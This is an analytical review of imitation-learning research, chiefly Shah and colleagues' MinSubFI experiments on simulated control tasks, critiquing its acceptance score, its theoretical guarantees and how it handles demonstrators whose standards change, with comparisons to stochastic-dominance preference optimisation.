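Shah and Ziebart tested the method on nine public data sets of recordings from three simulated robots. They scored each policy as a percentage of what an agent trained on the true reward achieves. The hand-made cost metrics measured only forward speed for one robot, and only forward and vertical speed for the other two. The method averaged 65.2 with these metrics and 64.7 with learned ones, while the ordinary Decision Transformer, which had the true reward, averaged 74.7. Shah and Ziebart report the gap with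 the Decision Transformer as less than 0.5 percentage points, but it is about 10. Counting the better of its two versions on each data set, the method beat the Decision Transformer on four of the nine and every other method in the comparison on two.

Most of the shortfall came from the three data sets that record an agent's attempts over the course of its training, and so mix very poor runs with decent ones. On the one for the hopping robot, the policy trained with hand-made metrics scored 40.5 and the Decision Transformer scored 82.7. Without these three data sets, the averages were 79.5 and 81.1. This weakness is surprising because subdominance is supposed to be most useful when demonstrations vary in quality. The cause could be the crude metrics, the single grade for each recording, or both, and the experiment does not separate them.

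## What the MinSubFI experiments measured

Shah and colleagues tested MinSubFI on five simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of environments for reinforcement learning. Cart-pole and lunar lander are the simpler tasks. The other three involve robots that move in a vertical plane: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. The robots receive reward for moving forward and keeping a healthy posture.

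### Demonstrators, features and rival methods

For each task, the researchers trained a deliberately mediocre policy with PPO and recorded 100 runs of it. The returns varied widely, from 18 to 4,293 for the walker (mean 968) and from 6 to 3,441 for the hopper (mean 939). For the lunar lander, they also recorded 100 runs by human non-experts using the joysticks of an Xbox 360 controller. The human runs had a higher mean return than the policy's, 173 against 112, though the worst human run scored far lower than the policy's worst.

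The lander always started with the same push over the same terrain. This makes comparisons between its trajectories fair, but the lander results can't show whether a policy works on new terrain.

The cost features come directly from the simulator's readings. For cart-pole and the lander they are squared positions, speeds and angles, and the paper's main list also includes a control cost for the lander, which penalises engine use. The robots' features include quantities that shrink as the robot moves faster or stands taller, and a control cost for effort. Shah and colleagues write that they chose the features carefully to avoid leaking the true reward. This claim is convincing for cart-pole but less so for the half-cheetah, because one of its four features is ten minus its forward speed, and the reward is mostly for forward speed.

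The experiments compared MinSubFI with behavioural cloning, GAIL, AIRL and two versions of T-REX. The second version learned its reward as a weighted sum of the same hand-chosen features that MinSubFI used. Both versions relied on quality labels, which ordinary MinSubFI doesn't need. Every method used the same base policy network, the same implementation of PPO and nearly the same settings, without extensive tuning. Settings that suit MinSubFI may not suit GAIL, for example, so a poor result for a rival method could be partly due to a lack of tuning.

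### The acceptance score

The experiments measure the rate of guaranteed acceptance, which is how often the imitator Pareto-dominates a demonstration, here on the basic features. Shah and colleagues divide this rate by the rate at which one randomly chosen demonstration does the same to another:

$$\text{acceptance score}=\frac{P\big(f(\xi)\preceq f(\tilde\xi)\big)}{P\big(f(\tilde\xi')\preceq f(\tilde\xi)\big)} .$$

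The paper expresses both probabilities in terms of acceptability, but only dominance is computable. An imitator with a score of 1 guarantees acceptance as often as another demonstration would. The denominator adjusts for how rare dominance is in each task.

The paper does not report the rates behind these ratios, but the scores put limits on them because no rate can exceed 1. These limits assume that all scores for a task share one denominator. The highest score on the walker is 8.73, so one demonstration dominates another at most 1/8.73 of the time, or about 11%. The online version of MinSubFI scores 1.44 on the same task, so its rate of guaranteed acceptance is at most 1.44/8.73, or about 16%. The same calculation gives limits of about 25% on the hopper, 46% on the lander, 48% on the half-cheetah and 99% on cart-pole. The cursor study's 78% was an absolute rate, so a score of 1.44 may seem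 more impressive beside it than it is.

### Scores and returns

Each synthetic-task cell in the table below gives the acceptance score followed by the mean true return. The returns are averages over three random seeds, and those in the first row are for held-out demonstrations. The last column has only returns because the paper gives no acceptance scores for human data.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Lander | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Lander, human data |
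|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1 / 116 | 1 / 113 | 1 / 858 | 1 / 686 | 1 / 891 | 173 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.19 / 70 | 0.00 / 164 | 0.00 / 671 | 0.00 / 1,283 | 8.73 / 526 | −75 |
| T-REX | 0.04 / 199 | 0.00 / −171 | 0.00 / 1,335 | 0.00 / 1,017 | 0.00 / 20 | −569 |
| T-REX with cost features | 0.00 / 199 | 0.00 / 195 | 0.00 / 2,657 | 0.00 / 1,535 | 0.00 / 90 | −310 |
| AIRL | 0.09 / 15 | 0.02 / −416 | 0.02 / 11 | 1.12 / 768 | 0.00 / −3 | −197 |
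| GAIL | 2.24 / 200 | 0.00 / 256 | 6.40 / 601 | 3.99 / 1,595 | 0.00 / 489 | −254 |
| MinSubFI, offline | 2.62 / 200 | 0.49 / 268 | 0.86 / 570 | 1.93 / 1,626 | 2.15 / 1,461 | −25 |
| MinSubFI, online | 2.64 / 198 | 1.03 / 268 | 1.63 / 1,470 | 1.93 / 1,591 | 1.44 / 1,688 | 193 |
| MinSubFI, fixed snippets | 2.68 / 199 | 1.16 / 268 | 1.29 / 1,070 | 1.85 / 1,591 | 1.46 / 1,861 | 6 |
| MinSubFI, optimised snippets | 2.59 / 197 | 1.49 / 266 | 1.38 / 849 | 1.77 / 1,576 | 1.54 / 1,446 | −76 |
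| MinSubFI, learned features | 2.04 / 200 | 2.24 / −269 | 1.46 / 1,373 | 1.74 / 1,463 | 1.86 / 2,592 | −487 |

The online version, both snippet versions and the version with learned features all score above 1 on all five synthetic tasks. GAIL, the best rival by this count, does so on three tasks, cloning and AIRL on one each, and T-REX on none. The online version also earns more than the average demonstration in every column, including the human one. On cart-pole and the half-cheetah, its mean return exceeds the best of the 100 demonstrations (194 and 1,483). On the hopper and the walker, it is far below the best demonstration.

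The cart-pole result is more impressive than it looks, because the return is the number of steps and every extra step adds cost. The policy balances the pole for 198 steps, compared with 116 for a demonstration, so it has much longer to accumulate cost. It still dominates demonstrations 2.64 times as often as they dominate each other, so it must be moving very little.

GAIL has the highest acceptance score on the hopper and the half-cheetah, and cloning has the highest on the walker, so the strongest argument for MinSubFI is its consistency across the five tasks. The comparison also favours MinSubFI, because its versions with hand-chosen features train on something close to the acceptance score, while cloning, GAIL, AIRL and the original T-REX do not. The high scores therefore show mainly that the optimisation works, which was not certain because the slopes can easily collapse to zero.

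Shah and colleagues observe that some version of MinSubFI gets the highest return on every task except the hopper. Picking the best of five versions for each task makes the method look better than it would in use, since a user would have to choose one in advance. The online version alone beats every rival on the lander (synthetic and human) and the walker, and is within a few points of the best rival on cart-pole and the half-cheetah. On the hopper it scores 1,470, compared with 2,657 for T-REX with cost features.

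The differences among the versions are mostly too small to interpret. Fixed snippets score slightly higher than whole trajectories on three tasks and lower on two, and the paper does not report the spread of these scores. On the walker, the online version's returns have a standard deviation of 479, which is larger than the difference between its returns and those of either snippet version.

### When acceptance and return disagree

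On the hopper task, the GAIL policy has an acceptance score of 6.40, the second highest in the table, but its return is 601, well below the demonstrations' 858. The behaviour-cloned policy on the walker task has the highest score, 8.73, but a return of 526 compared with the demonstrations' 891. On the lander task, the learned-feature policy has the best score and a return of −269. If the score measured acceptance in any ordinary sense, these three policies should be among the most acceptable in the study. Shah and colleagues note that GAIL's acceptance on the hopper does not translate into return, but they do not explain why.

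One possible explanation, though only a conjecture, is that the two robots fall over early. Suppose a demonstrated hopper stays up for 400 steps, and an imitator that moves identically falls after 200. The imitator's total on every feature is half the demonstration's, so it dominates the demonstration while earning about half the return. This is the early-ending failure again, though nobody trained the policy to end its runs early. GAIL and cloning copy how the demonstrator moves from step to step, and a slightly clumsy copy would fall sooner and therefore score better.

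Because of their features, short runs are more likely to score well for the hopper and the walker than for cart-pole. Most of the two robots' features stay between 0 and 1 at each step, so falling over adds little to the totals. The cart-pole features are squares, which grow quickly as the pole tips. AIRL's pole falls after 15 steps on average, and its acceptance score is only 0.09, while GAIL keeps the pole up for the full 200 steps and scores 2.24.

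Two results fit the conjecture badly. AIRL's hopper has a return of 11 and T-REX's walker a return of 20. In the standard versions of these tasks, a robot earns about a point for each step it stays healthy, so these runs were probably shorter still, but they score 0.02 and 0.00. Perhaps the robots thrashed so violently that a few steps took more effort than a whole demonstration, or perhaps they stayed upright while drifting backwards, which cancels the reward for staying healthy. The lengths of the runs would settle this, but the paper does not give them. Rescoring every run with padding would be another simple check.

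The lander result is harder to explain. A return of −269 suggests a crash, and a quick crash keeps the summed distance from the pad low, but not the summed speed. For a lander that drops without climbing, squared vertical speed added up over time is roughly the average speed multiplied by the height fallen, so a fast fall gives a higher total than a slow one. A crashing lander could dominate only demonstrations that fell about as fast or took a wasteful route. Some of the synthetic pilot's runs may fit that description, as its worst return was −196, but it isn't obvious that enough of them do.

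Shah and colleagues take the learned-feature version's scores as some evidence that a learner does not need to know the demonstrator's features. This version scores above 1 on every task, on features it never trained with, and has the best return in the study on the walker. The lander result greatly weakens this evidence, because a policy can apparently do well on the demonstrator's supposed features and still fail to land.

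The opposite disagreement, a high return with low acceptance, is easier to understand. GAIL earns a return of 256 on the synthetic lander, more than double the demonstrations' average, but its acceptance score is 0.00. A policy scores zero if it is worse than every demonstration on even one feature. Shah and colleagues attribute T-REX's low acceptance to aggressive optimisation of an estimated cost, which drives down a few features and neglects the others. T-REX keeps the pole upright almost perfectly, but the cart moves sideways much more than in the demonstrations, and they suggest that a demonstrator might object to that.

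A demonstrator might reject behaviour that scores zero, but the score does not show this, because acceptance does not require dominance. On the half-cheetah, T-REX with cost features scores 0.00, yet its mean return of 1,535 is higher than the best demonstration's. A demonstrator who judged by the true reward would presumably be pleased with most of its runs. The researchers know the reward that the synthetic demonstrators learned from, so they could have counted how often a run earns at least as much as a held-out demonstration. That would give the acceptance rate for a demonstrator who accepts any run at least as good as its own, but the paper reports only mean returns.

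In the lander experiments, versions of MinSubFI with nearly equal returns also have different scores. The offline, online and two snippet versions have returns between 266 and 268, but their scores range from 0.49 to 1.49. The earlier comparison of cloned and offline starting points followed the same pattern. It is unclear whether a pilot would notice the differences that the scores measure.

### Landings learned from people

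The human recordings are the closest the study comes to the situation the method is meant for. Shah and colleagues point out that these recordings are harder to learn from because people fly in different styles and make irregular mistakes. With these recordings, the online version has a return of 193, with a standard deviation of 5. The best rival, cloning, has a return of −75.

The human mean of 173 includes runs as bad as −419. A few such runs can lower a mean considerably, so a typical human landing may well have scored above 193. The experiment also used the continuous version of the lander, in which the pilot varies the engines' thrust instead of switching them on and off. If the synthetic experiments used the simpler on-off controls, as the environment's listed name suggests, the new controls may have contributed to the sharp drop in the rivals' scores, along with the use of human pilots.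 Given the modest tuning described above, it would also be rash to conclude that GAIL or T-REX cannot learn from people.

MinSubFI's other versions also fail. The version with fixed snippets scores 6, the offline version scores −25, and the version with optimised snippets scores −76. The version with learned features scores −487, which is worse than every competing method except the original T-REX. Only one of the ten policies trained on human data lands as well as the average person in the recordings.

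The snippet versions failed on varied human flying, where judging a run piece by piece ought to help most. There are several possible explanations, all untested. Human pilots differ in pace, so a fixed alignment may compare one pilot's approach with another's touchdown. The optimised alignment can leave out a bad stretch by matching a good one twice. Snippet training also cuts the imitator's flights short, so the loss doesn't include any crash that a poor approach would have caused later.

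The offline version, trained on recordings alone, reached a return of only −25. The online version started from there, and practice in the simulator added roughly 220 points.

### Removing the best or the worst demonstrations

Ziebart and colleagues claimed in 2022 that their objective is defined mainly by high-quality demonstrations. To test how far this holds for MinSubFI, Shah and colleagues sorted the synthetic demonstrations by true return and trained on the best or the worst 90%, 80%, 70% or 60%. They then measured the mean return of 100 runs of each policy and compared the online version of MinSubFI with T-REX and AIRL.

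On cart-pole, both MinSubFI and T-REX kept outperforming the best remaining demonstration as demonstration quality dropped. T-REX did exceptionally well on the half-cheetah. On the other three tasks, MinSubFI tended to have the better returns as the demonstrations got worse, and the researchers conclude that it is more robust to poor data than the other two methods.

The test supports that conclusion for return, but it did not measure acceptance. It also left out GAIL and cloning, the two methods with the highest acceptance scores in the main experiment. The result is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If the best demonstrations define the objective, deleting the best 40% should make a large difference, because they include most of the support demonstrations. A policy that still performs well without them must be guided by something else.

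The cost features may explain the results. Shah and colleagues describe them as properties that let an agent complete the task by minimising them. In cart-pole, knowing that the pole should stay upright and the cart should stay still is already most of what an agent needs to know. Syed and Schapire had checked for this by running their driving algorithm without demonstrations. It would be easy to do the same here by training PPO on a plain sum of the cost features, without the demonstrations.

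T-REX with cost features comes closest to such a control. Switching from raw observations to the hand-chosen features raised its return from −171 to 195 on the synthetic lander, from 1,335 to 2,657 on the hopper and from 1,017 to 1,535 on the half-cheetah, so the features carry a lot of information about the task. But they don't fully explain online MinSubFI's results, since T-REX with the same features scored only 90 on the walker and −310 on human data, where online MinSubFI did well.

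### Whose acceptance the scores describe

The paper reports acceptance scores only for synthetic demonstrators, and no person in the experiments judged whether a policy's behaviour was acceptable. For the landings flown by human players, it reports only returns, though those players could have watched the imitator fly and said whether they accepted its behaviour.

A policy trained with PPO is a strange stand-in for a person who satisfices, because it has no threshold for what is good enough. Its runs vary in quality because it is mediocre and its actions are partly random, not because any standard changed between runs. All 100 demonstrations of a task come from one policy with one fixed reward, so the experiments leave out the changing standards that motivated the approach. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed true return is a strong assumption from their own point of view, and they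 list experiments with dynamic and subjective notions of acceptability as future work.

No group outside the original team appears to have published a replication. *Value-Aligned Imitation via focused Satisficing* came from the same six researchers, so it is not an independent replication. Follow-up work by overlapping teams has moved towards other guarantees, such as the stochastic dominance that Farajzadeh and colleagues pursued in 2025. In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a policy using people's comparisons of its outputs. Their method starts from users' rankings and aims to guarantee an improvement for each user, even when users want different things. These rankings do come from the people whose approval matters, but someone can rank one output above another and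 find neither acceptable.

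## What changing acceptability requires of the learner

Shah and colleagues list guarantees for changing acceptability among the advantages of MinSubFI, and they name skill improvement and fatigue as possible causes of change. The claim rests on a theorem about demonstrations that the learner has not seen. Let $S_k$ be the set of support demonstrations for feature $k$ after training on $N$ demonstrations. On average, the policy is then γ-acceptable with

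$$\gamma = 1-\frac{1}{N}\Big|\bigcup_k S_k\Big| .$$

The union counts each demonstration once, even if it is a support demonstration for several features. Suppose 15 of 100 demonstrations are support demonstrations for distance and 12 for rotation, with 5 in both groups. The union then has 22 members, and γ is 0.78. Ziebart and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for Pareto dominance in 2022.

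### Leaving one demonstration out

For each of the 100 demonstrations, the proof considers training on the other 99 and checking whether the new policy dominates the one left out. If the missing demonstration was not a support demonstration, the original policy beat it by the full margin, so it added nothing to the loss. Training without it should therefore produce the same policy, which still beats it. If it was a support demonstration, the new policy may fail to dominate it. The proof counts every such case as a failure, which gives at most 22 failures in the 100 checks.

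The failure rate in such checks is an unbiased estimate of how often a policy trained on 99 demonstrations fails on a new one. The estimate is correct on average across possible sets of recordings, but if a particular set is unrepresentative, the policy can fail more often than estimated.

The bound can also be very cautious. For example, if the 100 demonstrations have totals of 1, 2, 3, ..., 100 on a single feature and the imitator has a total of 11.5, the rule for optimal slopes puts the edge of the margin at the 22nd demonstration, so γ is again 0.78. But the imitator has a lower total than 89 of the demonstrations. These 89 include half of the support demonstrations, which the imitator beats by less than the full margin.

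### Conditions that a neural policy may not meet

The argument depends on the recordings and future demonstrations being independent draws from the same distribution, but real recordings often come in clusters. The cursor study divided its data by task, so the same twenty people appear in the training and test sets. Its 78% therefore describes new movements by those people, and other people might be harder to beat.

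The step "training without it should produce the same policy" needs further justification. Deleting a demonstration that the policy beats comfortably does not change the loss for very similar policies, so the learned policy remains a local optimum. But the deleted demonstration may have raised the loss of a quite different policy, which could now be the best. To rule this out, Shah and colleagues require the achievable feature totals to form a convex set, meaning that any combination on the line between two achievable ones is also achievable. They argue that the loss has no separate local optima on such a set. Their proof starts from the fact that, with optimised slopes, the loss on a feature never falls as that feature rises. This is not enough for a sum over several features, because in the earlier example of two conflicting demonstrations, the midpoint scored worse than a copy of either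 one.

The guarantee can break when the set is not convex. Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, with feature totals of (0, 5) or (5, 0) and nothing in between. Half of all demonstrations have totals of (2, 10) and half have (10, 2), and both slopes stay at 1. The left-hand route beats every (2, 10) demonstration by the full margin but dominates no (10, 2) demonstration, and the right-hand route does the reverse. Training picks the route that dominates the majority of the sample. In random samples of ten, the majority averages 6.2 demonstrations, so the formula gives an average γ of 0.62, although either route dominates only half of new demonstrations. With samples of 100, the formula's average falls to 0.54, but a neural network can produce far more than two behaviours, so it has more ways to fit chance variation in a sample.

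A neural policy probably does not meet the theorem's conditions. PPO improves a policy in local steps and may not reach the global optimum. The theorem also treats the imitator's behaviour as one trajectory with one list of support demonstrations, but a policy with random actions produces many trajectories, each with its own list. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, online training started from an offline policy that had used every demonstration as a rollout. Deleting a non-support demonstration would change that starting point, and perhaps the final policy.

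Holding back some demonstrations for testing avoids most of these difficulties. If a policy dominates 78 out of 100 held-out demonstrations, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.69 to 0.85. The interval still assumes that the demonstrations are drawn independently, but it doesn't require convexity or a global optimum.

### A bound from the mean and spread

Ziebart and colleagues also give a bound that uses the size of the losses. If the subdominances of $N$ demonstrations have mean $m<1$ and standard deviation $s$, then

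$$\gamma \;\ge\; 1-\frac1N-\frac{N^2-1}{N^2}\,\frac{s^2}{(1-m)^2}.$$

This is a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean. A demonstration that the imitator fails to dominate has a subdominance of at least 1. Suppose 100 demonstrations have a mean subdominance of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A new demonstration has to be 0.8 above the mean to reach 1, which can happen at most about $(0.3/0.8)^2$, or 14%, of the time. Estimating the mean and standard deviation from a sample adds another percentage point to this limit, so γ is at least about 0.85.

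The average subdominance alone would give a bound of 0.8, so including the spread helps here. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the bound that includes the spread would drop to 0.60, and the one based on the average alone would be better.

The theorem assumes that the subdominances are a fair sample of what new demonstrations would produce. Training lowers the subdominances of the training demonstrations, so they are not a fair sample. Anyone applying the bound to a learned policy should calculate the mean and deviation on demonstrations that the learner did not use.

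### Which changes dominance absorbs

Both bounds let every demonstration have its own aspiration set, provided that past and future demonstrations come from the same distribution. How much change this covers depends on what changes:

| What changes | Does dominating a demonstration guarantee acceptance? | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Yes | Demonstrators who accept their own demonstrations |
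| The weights | Yes, if none is negative | A measurement of every feature that might matter |
| The context | Yes, within one context | Runs and demonstrations from matching contexts |
| The sign of a weight | No | A limit on the weight, or an exact tie on the feature |
| An unmeasured feature | No | A measurement, or a measured feature that tracks it |
| The standard, along a trend | Only by the recorded standards | Dates, and a forecast |
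| The standard, in response to the imitator | Only by the old standard | New judgements from people who have seen the imitator |

Changing thresholds are the easy case, because each recorded demonstration meets the threshold that applied when it was made. If a pilot tolerates a cost of 12 on Monday but only 3 on Tuesday, Monday's landing has a cost below 12 and Tuesday's has a cost below 3. An imitator that dominates the Tuesday landing therefore meets Tuesday's limit, even if the learner has no information about the change.

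Weights can vary just as freely, but this is demanding because the imitator then can't be worse on any feature. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) uses a less demanding comparison. It collects the possible directions of preference as the rows of a matrix $W$, and one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every direction and better in at least one. Ignoring ties, the condition for costs is $Wf(\xi)\le Wf(\tilde\xi)$. With one row per feature, this is ordinary Pareto dominance. The rows (1, 0) and (1, 10) express the earlier limit that rotation matters at most ten times as much as distance.

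The matrix can also represent a weight whose sign differs between passengers. Suppose that all passengers dislike delay, but some dislike speed and others enjoy it, and nobody cares more about a unit of speed than about a unit of delay. The rows are then (1, 1) and (1, −1). To satisfy both, the learner must reduce delay by at least as much as it changes speed in either direction. If there is no limit on how much people care about speed, the learner is safe only if it goes back to matching the demonstration's speed exactly.

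The learner needs to compare runs with demonstrations made in the same context, which takes more care than the definition suggests. Suppose that half of the demonstrations come from calm days and cost 10, and half come from windy days and cost 20. An imitator with costs of 9 on calm days and 18 on windy days dominates every demonstration made in the same weather. If nobody recorded the weather and the learner pairs runs with demonstrations at random, the imitator dominates in only 75% of pairs, because its windy runs cost more than the calm demonstrations. Random pairing can also overstate how well an imitator does. One with costs of 12 and 22 never dominates a demonstration made in the same weather, but it dominates in 25% of random pairs.

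Matching the weather does not help if the weather becomes windier. An imitator that dominates 90% of calm demonstrations and 50% of windy ones has an overall rate of 82% when four days in five are calm, but 58% when four in five are windy. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) treats a similar problem for models that take a user's preference weights as an input. It includes a lemma that training on the average over preferences can ignore a rare and difficult group, and it proposes training against an adversary who chooses the distribution of preferences instead. If someone records the weather, an imitator could likewise take it as an input and train hardest on the weather in which it does worst.

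Comparing measured features cannot account for a standard that concerns something unmeasured. If pilots begin to care about fuel and the learner measures only position and rotation, the imitator could dominate every demonstration and still burn more fuel than any pilot would accept. The exception is when fuel use depends only on the measured features and never falls as they rise. A new concern about a measured feature does no harm, because it only raises that feature's weight from zero. This is a reason to measure features that nobody cares about yet, although each extra feature makes dominance harder to achieve.

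### When the standard follows a trend

Suppose a pilot records 50 landings while learning to fly, and the cost falls by one each time, from 100 to 51. A policy with a cost of 60 dominates the 41 landings with a cost of 60 or more, which is 82% of them. The pilot keeps improving, and the policy dominates none of the next ten landings, whose costs fall from 50 to 41.

Neither bound reflects this, because both ignore the order of the demonstrations. Shuffling the dates would not change the average subdominance or the number of support demonstrations. If the same 50 costs came in the opposite order, from a pilot who was tiring, the next ten landings would have costs of 101 to 110, and the policy would dominate all of them. The two sets of recordings differ only in their dates, so no method that discards the dates can produce both correct forecasts, which are 0% for the original order and 100%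 for the reverse.

Shah and colleagues' claim about skill improvement and fatigue therefore holds when the mix of skill and fatigue across demonstrations stays fixed. The theorem's assumption of a single distribution can still hold if one demonstration in five always comes from a tired pilot and one in three from a novice, but it does not hold for a group of novices who are all becoming experts.

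A trend towards fatigue looks harmless in this example only because the pilot's standard falls along with the performance. Tired pilots may also fly worse than they would like. They would then reject their own landings, so a learner could dominate those landings and still fall short of what the pilots would accept.

The pilot may still accept the policy for a while after the guarantee is lost. If the improving pilot tolerates any cost less than 15 above that of the latest landing, the thresholds for the next ten landings fall from 65 to 56. The policy is acceptable for the first five and unacceptable from the sixth. The margin in the training loss can also keep a policy acceptable for longer. A policy that had reached a cost of 41 would dominate all 60 landings, and each further unit of cost reduction would cover one more landing. When features conflict, though, the learner may be unable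 to build up such a margin.

A designer can look for a trend by testing on the most recent demonstrations. If the 50 landings were shuffled before some were set aside for testing, the policy would dominate about 82% of the test set. It dominates only one of the last ten, whose costs fall from 60 to 51. When a demonstrator's skill improves, the training data is worse than the test data. The cursor study tested the opposite mismatch by deleting slow movements from the training set alone, which made the training data better than the test data.

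The rate of dominance can fall by no more than the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions of demonstrations, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A small shift can therefore lower the rate only slightly. If the distance is 0.05, a rate of 0.78 stays at 0.73 or higher. The improving pilot's old and new costs do not overlap, so the distance is 1 and the inequality gives no guarantee.

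### Standards that respond to the imitator

Simon suggested that aspirations rise when good options are easy to find, which is a reason to expect trends. The economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten developed the idea into *aspiration adaptation theory* in 1962. In this theory, a person has a separate aspiration level for each of several goals and no common scale for comparing the goals. If the current levels are attainable, the person raises one, giving priority to the most urgent goal, and if they are not, the person lowers the level that is easiest to give up. In a laboratory experiment, people changed their levels largely as the theory predicts, and in many cases they settled at levels that hardly moved for several periods. If demonstrators behave this way, their standards will tighten on one feature at a time, and the trend may end by itself.

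Gilboa and Schmeidler argue in *Case Based Optimization* that aspirations should follow actual performance in the long run. They treat the aspiration level as a judgment of what a person can reasonably hope for, and a sensible judgment has to consider results. For someone who watches an imitator every day, those results include the imitator's performance.

In a toy version of such a rule, a demonstrator's threshold starts at 10 and moves halfway towards the cost of each run. An imitator that always costs 5 stays acceptable, because the threshold sinks towards 5 without ever reaching it. Another imitator alternates between 4 and 6, so its average cost is also 5. The demonstrator accepts its first three runs, but the threshold soon settles into a cycle between about 4.7 and 5.3, and the demonstrator then rejects every run that costs 6. The alternating imitator ends up with half the acceptance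 rate of the steady one, although every run of both would have met the original threshold.

The rule can also make the demonstrator more lenient. If an imitator alternates between 19 and 21, the demonstrator rejects every run at first. The threshold then climbs to around 20, and half of the runs become acceptable even though the imitator has not improved. The encyclopedia entry *Satisficing Behavior* describes this kind of adjustment as psychologically healthy but also a possible source of disaster, since habits can outlast their usefulness. A rising acceptance rate may therefore mean only that people have got used to poor behaviour.

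The entry also reports economists' objection that a moving target provides no fixed standard of rationality. Using the probability of acceptance as a training target raises the same problem. Once the imitator changes people's standard, a designer has to choose whether to train for the standard they held before they saw the imitator, the one they hold after a month with it, or some other, and the mathematics does not settle the choice.

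### Using the order of the demonstrations, and asking again

Some methods infer a demonstrator's goal from how its behaviour improves. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX could do this with a learner that improved unevenly, by ranking later attempts above earlier ones. In *Learning from a Learner* (2019), Jacq, Geist and colleagues assume that the observed agent's policy improves as it learns, and they infer the reward from the changes. Such methods can show an imitator which changes are improvements, so it can outperform the demonstrator's behaviour so far. They do not show how much improvement is enough, and they would give wrong results for a pilot who flies worse as he or she tires, because they assume that later behaviour is better.

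A simpler remedy is to give recent demonstrations more weight. When a demonstrator improves on every feature, subdominance already achieves much of this effect, because the old demonstrations are the easiest to beat and drop out of the loss. Weighting by date matters more when priorities change. If a pilot used to land fast and hard and now lands slowly and gently, the old landings remain support demonstrations for speed and keep pulling the imitator towards fast landings until someone gives them less weight.

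Discounting older demonstrations reduces the information available to the learner. If each demonstration counts 10% less than the one after it, even a very long record carries only about as much information as 19 equally weighted demonstrations. Discounting also lags behind a continuing trend. Even if the learner used only the pilot's last ten landings, a policy that dominated half of them would dominate none of the next ten. The designer could extrapolate the trend and aim for 41, but people eventually stop improving, and aiming too far ahead sacrifices other features for no benefit.

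The remaining option is to ask the demonstrator again. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses an imitator that does this throughout its life. The imitator keeps a set of models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well each has predicted the demonstrator's actions, and updates the weights only when the demonstrator acts. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to that action, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to act. If two leading models give a pair of actions probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.4, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3.

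Under one of the paper's theorems, the true model has a probability of at least $1-\alpha/w$ of staying among the leading models for ever, where $w$ is its starting weight and $\alpha$ is the weight a model needs to count as leading. With $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, that is 99%. Each model predicts actions from the whole history, so a model can describe a demonstrator who gradually changes, but the theorem assumes that such a model was in the set from the start. If the demonstrator has changed in a way that none of the leading models allows for, and those models all agree on a prediction, the imitator will not ask the demonstrator. Because the method copies actions, it would also have to collect judgements to learn what the demonstrator accepts.

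Asking people again after they have seen the imitator brings back the feedback described above. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies language models whose current version influences the data for the next update, and warns that small design choices can compound across updates. To separate the imitator's influence from other changes in people's standards, a designer could keep collecting demonstrations from some people who have never seen it.

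### Users who want different things

Acceptability can also vary between people at the same time. Many methods for training language models fit one reward function to everyone's choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that this can fail even if the same kind of model fits each individual perfectly. Suppose half of the users prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each. In the standard model, where the odds multiply, they prefer A to C with probability 0.99. The other half choose at random. Across all users, the first two preferences each have a probability of 0.7. A single reward function fitted to those two would predict 0.84 for A over C, but the actual probability is 0.74.

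*Stochastically dominant preference optimisation*, which Farajzadeh and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, does not use a common reward function. It starts from an existing policy and users' rankings of its outputs, and looks for a new policy that is at least as good for every user. This means that the new policy's expected reward must be at least as high as the old one's under every reward function that agrees with the user's ranking. Equivalently, for every $k$, the new policy must be at least as likely as the old one to produce one of the user's top $k$ outputs.

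Although the paper does not frame it this way, this definition implies that the new policy's acceptance rate is at least as high as the old one's if the user accepts every output above some point in their ranking. A reward of 1 for those outputs and 0 for the rest agrees with the ranking, and its expected value is the probability of acceptance. The result holds wherever that point is, so it still holds if the user later becomes stricter or more lenient, as long as their ranking stays the same.

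The method relies on the fact that moving probability from one output to another makes no user worse off if every user ranks the second at least as high as the first. Suppose that a policy produces A, B, C and D equally often, one user ranks them A, B, C, D, and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Both prefer A and B to C and D, so the policy can stop producing C and D. It can't move probability between A and B without making one of the users worse off. The algorithm goes through the users in random order and gives each user's favourite output the probability of any outputs that everyone ranks below it. If the user who prefers A goes first, A ends up with 75% and B with 25%. The reverse order reverses the shares, so on average each gets half. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy towards these targets.

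The experiment used a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal. Two artificial users both preferred short paths, but one wanted the robot to avoid certain grey regions and the other did not care about them. The starting policy came from behavioural cloning. One baseline optimised a weighted combination of the users' true rewards, and the other, self-play preference optimisation, learned from direct comparisons between outputs. Reward changes are measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward. To measure stochastic dominance, the researchers tried to pair 100 new runs with 100 old ones so that the user preferred the new run in each pair, and they reported the share of runs that could be paired this way.

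| Method | Reward change, user 1 | Reward change, user 2 | Dominance, user 1 | Dominance, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined true rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play | +1.80 | −0.22 | 100% | 41.0% |
| Stochastic dominance | +0.62 | +0.44 | 100% | 98.8% |

Only the new method improved results for both users. Its runs also kept both styles of path, with a range of compromises between them, while the policy trained on combined rewards ended up with only one style. But the first user gained much less from the new method than from self-play. Self-play raised an equal mixture of the two users' rewards by 1.77 standard deviations and the new method raised it by 1.09, so a designer who cares only about the total would choose self-play.

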